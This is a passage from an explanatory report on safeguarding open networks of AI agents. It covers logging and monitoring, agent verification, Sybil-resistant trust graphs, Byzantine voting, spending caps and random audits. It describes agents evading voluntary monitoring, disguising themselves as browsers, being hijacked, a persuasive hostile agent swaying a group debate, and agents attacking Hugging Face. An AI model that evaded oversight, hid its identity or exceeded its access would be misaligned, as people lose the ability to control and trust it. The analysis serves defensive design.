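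People accept monitoring elsewhere for similar reasons. Shareholders rely on audits to check on managers, and citizens can request government records. *Governing AI Agents (2025)* points out that agents may even be easier to monitor than people, because developers can design them to record their actions automatically. But it also warns that agents act at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring can't match.

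Chan and colleagues call for more research into these measures rather than immediate adoption, partly because the measures could harm privacy and concentrate power. How much harm they do depends on who holds the data. The company that deploys an agent can usually see everything the agent produces, while an outside service sees only the part that involves it. A log therefore exposes the data to someone new only if it leaves the deployer, for example by going to a central monitor.

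An operator can keep its log local and publish a short fingerprint of it every hour. If a dispute arises, the operator shows a judge the relevant entries, and the fingerprint proves that it hasn't changed them since. In Lyon, this would give the architects evidence without their having to send their tender document to a monitor. An operator could still write false entries, but the other party's log might contradict them. Local logs don't help much with the biased hiring agent, because the evidence is spread over many companies that have no dispute with each other.

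Privacy organisations have a strong argument against central monitoring, even when its purpose is good. Data collected to catch dangerous agents would also interest competitors, tax authorities and criminals, and most of it would be about people who had done nothing wrong. The experience with OCSP supports this argument, since even a non-profit that didn't want the data decided the only safe course was to stop receiving it.

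### Who decides which agents may use the web

Website owners have already begun to sort agents into welcome and unwelcome ones, often through Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its software as an ordinary browser to visit sites that had told it to stay away. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and forbidden all automated visitors. When it asked Perplexity's search tool about these sites, the tool gave detailed answers. The company responded that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from collecting pages in bulk.

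Later that month, Cloudflare introduced a category of "signed agents", which identify themselves with Web Bot Auth signatures. Operators apply to Cloudflare to have their agents listed, and websites that use Cloudflare can choose to allow the listed agents.

One argument for verifying agents is that websites pay for automated visits but may earn nothing from them, because agents don't look at advertisements. If a site can't tell an honest agent from a scraper, the safest policy is to block both. Signatures let the site admit the honest one. Shops may also want to know whether a person or a program is placing an order. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that, Amazon said, hid that it was an agent. The site owner also makes the final decision about which agents to admit, and Cloudflare only provides the tools.

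Critics reply that an agent working for a user resembles a browser, and nobody needs permission to choose a browser. A blind person's agent that reads pages aloud might look just like a scraper. Critics also worry about one company maintaining a list that affects so much of the web. A large developer can easily get onto the list, while a student with a home-made agent may not know it exists. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots, so it benefits when sites see unknown agents as threats.

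Both sides have a reasonable case, and a lot depends on how sites treat unknown agents by default. Anyone can publish a Web Bot Auth key without asking Cloudflare, and any site can check the signature itself. The list is a convenience if sites admit unknown agents and slow down only those that cause trouble. But if most sites block every agent that isn't on it, agents effectively have to be listed to use the web, even though no law requires it. Most site owners probably never change the default, so whoever sets it has much of the power. Anonymous rate limits could reduce the conflict, because a site that only wants to prevent overload doesn't need to know who its visitors are.

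### Why compulsory monitoring needs someone who can exclude

A rule that every agent must accept monitoring has no effect unless agents that refuse lose something, so someone must be able to cut them off from things they need, such as a model, a computer, payments or websites. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help oversee large deployments that no model provider runs. This could work for agents that need a data centre, but not for those that run on their owners' laptops.

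In a permissionless network, nobody has this power. Anyone can create an identity, so an agent that loses one can return with another. Participants may refuse to deal with unmonitored agents, but they can't make others refuse. If 90% of sellers turn such an agent away, it can still buy from the other 10%. Ramil and colleagues, who design for permissionless systems, reject centrally issued identifiers for agents partly because these depend on a registrar that everybody trusts. A network that appointed a registrar to enforce monitoring would no longer be permissionless.

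Voluntary monitoring mostly covers honest agents, because harmful ones have reason to decline it. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 agents are harmful, and 95% of honest agents accept monitoring but only 10% of harmful ones do. The monitor then watches 94,050 honest agents to catch at most 100 harmful ones, and the other 900 go unobserved.

Even so, a relying party learns something from a refusal. In the same example, about 15% of the agents that refuse are harmful, compared with 0.1% of those that accept. Relying parties therefore have good reason to avoid agents that refuse, even if no central authority tells them to. But the 4,950 honest agents that refuse, perhaps because they handle medical records or legal advice, would lose business for keeping their clients' affairs private.

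## Limiting harm without verifying every agent

The architects in Lyon can't make an unknown seller accept monitoring, and they may never learn who runs it. But they control their own money, documents and agent, so they can limit in advance how much harm an unknown seller could do to them. These safeguards still require verifying some parties, but usually far fewer than everyone in the system.

### Limiting what an agent can do

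Reid and colleagues describe two opposite ways for an organisation to send an agent into an open environment. It can restrict the agent to a narrow goal and few tools, or it can leave the agent free to do many kinds of work and have it follow voluntary shared standards. In the second case, the agent has to find others that follow the same standards, verify that they do, and connect to common infrastructure such as identity registries.

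A locked-down agent is safer because the harm it can do depends less on which agents it meets. For example, some customer service agents only give standard answers or help people choose from a catalogue. Such an agent can't send money to a fraudster if it has no payment tool. Reid and colleagues recommend a test in which people take the place of the agent's language model and try to break out of the agent's limits. Limits that hold against a hostile person should also hold if someone hijacks the model.

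However, an agent this restricted couldn't negotiate with a translation company. Shared standards would let agents do more, but the infrastructure for them is immature and can itself fail, so restricting an agent's scope is more dependable for now.

Services that receive requests from agents can also set limits. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, recommends checking whatever evidence an agent carries and separately limiting the action. The limits include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the user before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. Some agents work through their user's own browser and look exactly like the user, so a service can't rely on detecting them and has to apply the same limits to every session.

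### Caps, staged payments and checks on results

The architects could allow their agent to spend $300 a day in total. A limit of $60 per seller wouldn't be enough, because an operator with 1,000 fake sellers could take $60,000 without exceeding it. The bank should enforce the total, since an attacker who hijacks the agent could get it to ignore its own rules. Nobody has to verify the sellers, although the bank does have to verify that the account belongs to the architects.

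Reid and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which stop an agent when it acts or calls its tools too often, or uses too many resources. They note that the thresholds are hard to choose. If the architects' agent normally makes 20 purchases a day, a limit of 40 would stop it fairly soon if it malfunctioned, but would also stop it when it legitimately needed to make 50 purchases before a deadline.

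Staged payment reduces the loss on a single job. A buyer who needs a 40-page document translated can send it in four batches of ten pages and pay $15 after receiving each translated batch. If one side disappears, the other loses at most $15, either as a payment for useless work or as unpaid work.

Delayed settlement gives the buyer more time to notice a problem. Suppose a third party holds the $60 for a week, and buyers discover 80% of bad translations in that time. The average loss from a bad translation falls from $60 to $12. With a month, buyers might discover 95%, reducing the loss to $3, but honest sellers would also wait a month for their money. The buyer and seller both have to trust whoever holds the payment and settles disputes.

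These measures can't recover a leaked document. The architects can limit that damage only before they send the document, for example by removing the client's name and the prices. They could also require a person to approve anything confidential before the agent sends it.

The effort needed to check results depends on how much work the buyer orders. An operator can create a million sellers without adding to the architects' workload, because the architects check only the translations they buy. They still need a reviewer they trust.

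### How SybilLimit bounds the number of false identities

Relying parties can also limit their exposure by starting from people they already trust. An operator's false identities can vouch for each other endlessly, but they need honest people to connect them to everyone else.

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) starts from a network of trust between people. It calls a connection between an honest user and a malicious one an attack edge. An operator can create any number of identities and connect them to each other, but it gets another attack edge only by winning an honest person's trust, and the design relies on this bottleneck.

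The protocol decides whether to accept a newcomer as follows:

1. Every user sets up a fixed, random routing table. The table pairs each connection on which a message can arrive with one on which it leaves.
2. The newcomer sends its public key along many random routes, each using a different set of tables. The user at the end of each route records the key under the last connection that the route crossed.
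3. The user who is checking the newcomer has also sent out many routes. It looks for a connection where one of its own routes and one of the newcomer's both ended.
4. If it finds one, it accepts the newcomer, unless that connection has already let in far more than its share.

Two honest users are likely to find a shared endpoint for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. In a network with m connections, each user needs only √m routes, up to a constant factor.

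False identities do much worse. All routes that cross the same attack edge into the honest part of the network merge there, because the routing tables are fixed. They differ only in how many steps they have left. If routes are w steps long, one attack edge can therefore place keys at no more than w endpoints per set of tables, even with a million identities behind it. With r sets of tables, that makes rw endpoints. Each matches one of the checking user's r endpoints with a chance proportional to r/m, so the number of false identities that get through is proportional to

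r<sup>2</sup>w/m

Since r is proportional to √m, the number depends only on w, which grows with the logarithm of the number of users.

The protocol mainly guarantees that, with high probability, nearly every honest user will accept nearly all other honest users and only O(log n) false identities per attack edge, where n is the number of honest users. In a simulated network of a million users, the average was about 10 false identities per attack edge, compared with nearly 2,000 for an earlier protocol. The attacker would need almost 100,000 attack edges for its false identities to outnumber the honest users. Yu and colleagues also proved that no protocol based on the same property of social networks can reduce the number of false identities per attack edge towards zero.

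### When the guarantee fails

This property, called fast mixing, means that the position of a random walk through the network soon depends very little on where it started. If honest users form separate communities with few connections between them, the protocol can't easily distinguish an isolated community from a group of false identities. Yu and colleagues tested three real networks, the largest with nearly a million people, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Those networks connected people, however, and a network of agents that mostly trade within one industry or language might mix more slowly.

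The guarantee also requires attack edges to be rare. *SybilFence* (2013) points out that more attack edges still let in more false identities, so their operators have a reason to keep asking real users for connections. It proposes giving less weight to the connections of users who receive negative feedback. This helps only if people report unwanted requests.

Yu and colleagues intended the connections to represent much stronger trust than a history of transactions provides. If a single $1 job created a connection between agents, an operator could get 100,000 attack edges by doing 100,000 of these jobs, and its customers would pay it $100,000 for the work. A safer version would connect principals who know each other. Each principal would then have to verify a few acquaintances instead of every agent.

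Limiting how many newcomers each member can vouch for also helps. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) studies currencies whose members certify each other. If a new member needs δ certifications, a member can issue at most Δ, and the attackers have c left to issue, the number of false members within k steps of the attackers is at most

c((Δ − δ + 1)<sup>k</sup> − 1) / (Δ − δ)

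If δ is 5, Δ is 10 and c is 10, the bound is 10 false members within one step, 70 within two and 430 within three. Such a system therefore has to reject members who are too many steps from established ones, which also makes it harder for honest people with few connections to join.

### Putting a limit on payments

A buyer usually cares more about how much money false identities can take than how many there are. Suppose three honest agents each extend $50 of trust to members of a group that one operator secretly controls. Every payment from an honest agent to the group has to use some of that trust, so the false members can take at most $150 at a time, whether there are ten of them or 10,000.

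This works only if the false members can't all use the same $150 of trust. *AgentValve* ensures this by reserving trust during each payment:

1. The buyer's software looks for one or more paths of trust from the buyer to the seller that can together carry the full amount.
2. A smart contract verifies the paths, makes the payment and reserves the amount on every connection it uses. No other payment can use that trust in the meantime.
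3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds new trust, equal to the payment, directly from the buyer to the seller.
4. If the buyer is dissatisfied, the contract permanently removes the reserved trust. If the buyer gives a neutral answer or none before a deadline, the contract releases the trust without adding any.

In the tests, adding up to 10,000 false identities did not increase the possible loss. Under two simpler rules, which set payment limits from the number or value of good reviews, the possible loss rose to 10,000 times what it was with a single identity. The result follows from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

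A payment over a single connection costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer. That fee would be minor for a $60 translation but too high for a payment of a few cents.

The bigger difficulty is that the system rejects many payments. The researchers built a 1,055-agent network from Ethereum transactions and simulated a denser one with 8,192 agents. They sampled 100 payment requests on each and varied the length and number of paths a payment could use.

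| Longest path | Most paths per payment | Accepted in the Ethereum network | Accepted in the simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 connections | 1 | 13% | 0% |
| 6 connections | 4 | 41% | 85% |
| 10 connections | 8 | 50% | 100% |

In the Ethereum network, 44% of requests would have failed under any settings because there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller. The method looks practical for a dense network, but agents don't have such a network yet.

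### What the payment limit leaves out

The $150 limit applies at any one moment and doesn't cap losses over time. If the group does $1,000 of honest work and gets positive feedback, the amount it can take rises by $1,000. A buyer may also discover a bad translation only after the deadline. By then the contract has already restored the trust, so the same seller can cheat someone else.

The limit also depends on which agents are honest. If an attacker takes over one of the three agents that trusted the group, that agent becomes part of the group. The possible loss then includes whatever other honest agents had trusted it with.

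Malicious buyers can cause a different kind of damage by hiring honest sellers and reporting dissatisfaction. With paths of up to ten connections, each dollar they pay can destroy up to $9 of trust between honest agents. They can also repeatedly keep trust reserved until the deadline by withholding feedback.

New sellers start with no trust from anyone. They can pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from a trust anchor, one of a few agents that the system treats as honest from the start. Somebody therefore has to verify the trust anchors. An attacker can pay the fee too, but it has to pay $60 for each extra $60 it could steal.

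### Agreement among agents when some are faulty

Sometimes several agents have to decide something together, such as whether to release a payment they hold for a buyer and seller. Some of them may lie, and may tell different agents different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault.

Suppose one of three agents is dishonest. The first tells the second to release the payment and tells the third to refuse. When the other two compare messages, the third tells the second that it was told to refuse. The second can't tell whether the first gave conflicting instructions or the third is lying about what it heard. With a fourth agent, each honest agent can compare three reports and follow the majority.

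Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that agreement in this setting requires more than two thirds of the participants to be honest. A system with 1,000 honest agents can therefore withstand 499 faulty ones but not 500, and 500 false identities would cost 5 cents at the price assumed earlier.

Digital signatures improve this result, because an agent can no longer misreport what another signed. Honest agents can then agree on what a particular sender said even if more than a third of the participants are faulty. But signatures don't help when agents are counting votes and most of the votes come from false identities.

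Agents built on language models can still agree when they vote on a fixed question, such as whether to release a payment, as long as fewer than a third are faulty throughout. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes a little too far when it argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to these agents because their answers vary, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and the number of compromised agents can grow as an infection spreads. But the participants can't easily know whether the faulty share stays below a third, and the answer they agree on may be wrong.

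Some designs need fewer agents because they assume that faulty agents aren't malicious. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as honest mistakes, so 2f + 1 agents are enough to outvote f wrong ones. To tolerate 100 faulty agents, an operator needs 201 agents instead of 301. This assumption is reasonable for a company that runs all the agents itself, but an open system has to allow for agents that lie.

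*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports good performance even when 85.7% of agents were faulty. Its method gives more weight to agents that are more confident in their answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that this implicitly assumes faulty agents report their confidence honestly. A hostile operator would have its agents claim to be certain, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work against an attack.

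### Shared models and shared faults

Fault tolerance is most useful when agents fail independently. Suppose 100 companies run one agent each, and the group can tolerate 33 faulty agents. If 40 of the companies use the same model and an attacker finds a sentence that misleads it, 40 agents can fail at once. Identity checks would not have revealed the problem, because every company is real and separate.

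The companies could use a wider range of models, but Reid and colleagues point out that nobody in an open system can observe how many agents depend on each one. Agents can also influence each other. In an experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, one persuasive, hostile agent joined a debate between models. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of its members moved towards a false answer. An honest agent may therefore end up voting with the attacker.

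Having agents vote before they see each other's answers would reduce their influence on one another. The marketplace's architects could also choose a small committee and verify that its members have different owners and use different models. The committee needs four members to tolerate one faulty agent, or 31 to tolerate ten. These numbers don't grow with the size of the marketplace, so verifying a committee is much easier than verifying every agent.

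### Random audits

An audit can discourage cheating even if it covers only a small share of jobs. Suppose a seller gains g if it cheats on a job without an audit, and loses F if an audit catches it. If the marketplace audits each job with probability p, the seller's average profit from cheating is

(1 − p)g − pF

This is negative when

p > g / (g + F)

If cheating on a translation saves the seller $10, the share of jobs that the marketplace has to audit depends on the penalty:

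| Penalty | Share of jobs to audit | Audits per day for 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 10,000 |
| $10 | 50% | 5,000 |
| $90 | 10% | 1,000 |
| $990 | 1% | 100 |

At $1.50 per audit, auditing enough to make cheating break even costs the marketplace $15,000 a day without a penalty and about $150 a day with a $990 penalty. The marketplace should audit slightly more than this so that cheating loses money.

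The marketplace must be able to collect the penalty. A refundable bond lets it do this without identifying the seller. If the seller has no bond and can get a new identity for free, the penalty is close to zero and the marketplace has to audit almost every job.

The formula treats each job separately, which can be misleading when a seller takes many jobs at once. Suppose a seller with one $990 bond cheats on 100 jobs before any audit is complete. If the marketplace audits 1% of jobs, the seller gains about $990 on average from the unaudited jobs. It has about a 63% chance of being caught by at least one audit, so it loses about $628 of its bond on average, for an average net gain of about $362. The marketplace can prevent this by requiring a larger bond from sellers with more unfinished jobs, or by holding their payments until the audits are complete.

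Auditors also make mistakes. If an audit catches only half of the cheating, the marketplace has to audit twice as many jobs. If 1% of audits wrongly find an honest seller guilty, a 1% audit rate and a $990 penalty cost honest sellers about 10 cents per job on average. But the loss falls on a few sellers, who each lose their entire deposit, so sellers need a way to appeal.

The seller must not know which jobs will be audited until it has delivered them. The marketplace and the seller can each contribute a secret number to the random draw, after publishing a hash of it so that neither can change its number later. Both still have to trust the auditor, but they need to verify only one auditor and a sample of the work.

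Audits work best when the possible gain is small and the evidence is easy to find. If a seller could make $50,000 by leaking the tender document, deterring the leak with a $990 penalty would require auditing about 98% of jobs. An audit of the translation probably wouldn't reveal the leak anyway.

### Costs for honest users

All these safeguards make an open system somewhat less open. Spending caps and narrow permissions stop agents from doing some useful work. Trust graphs favour agents whose principals already have connections, and bonds favour agents whose principals have money. A new translation company might have to do many small jobs before a customer could pay it for a large one.

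Having the principal confirm every purchase also slows deals. If an agent makes 200 purchases a day and each confirmation takes 30 seconds, the principal needs 100 minutes a day to confirm them all. Most people would soon approve them without looking. It makes more sense to ask only about purchases that are large, unusual or impossible to reverse, and to rely on the caps for the rest.

Large deals can justify more of these costs. A buyer could risk losing $60 to an unknown translator, use a bond and staged payments for a $2,000 job, and verify the principal before prepaying $8,000. Honest newcomers could then start with small jobs, but a seller that wants to cheat could also complete small jobs honestly until somebody offers it a large one.

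### Harm from many small permitted actions

Limits on individual agents can fail when one operator combines many small actions. If architects split a tender document among several translation agents and one operator runs them all, that operator can reassemble the document without any agent exceeding its permissions.

Large numbers of permitted actions can also overwhelm a service. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. With that increase, an office with enough staff for 1,000 objections would receive 5,000. People were using AI to exercise a legal right, and Loosemore found no sign that autonomous agents had begun to flood services. But the example shows why a limit of one objection per resident wouldn't protect the office. A limit on the total would protect it only by making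 residents wait or turning some away.

Most of these safeguards also protect only the parties to a deal. Hugging Face hadn't hired or paid the agents that attacked it in July 2026, so limits on payments or trust between agents wouldn't have helped. It needed ordinary computer security, and the operator needed tighter limits on what its agents could access.

Mapping which agents interact and where their abilities are concentrated could help identify dangerous combinations. Reid and colleagues note that open environments lack the infrastructure for this because no single platform sits between the participants. Such mapping would also bring back the privacy problems of central monitoring.

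An emergency stop faces a similar obstacle. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too quickly because it runs the market. Agents in an open system may use many marketplaces, registries and identity providers, and no single operator can halt them all. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought these operators together to arrange a joint stop, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.
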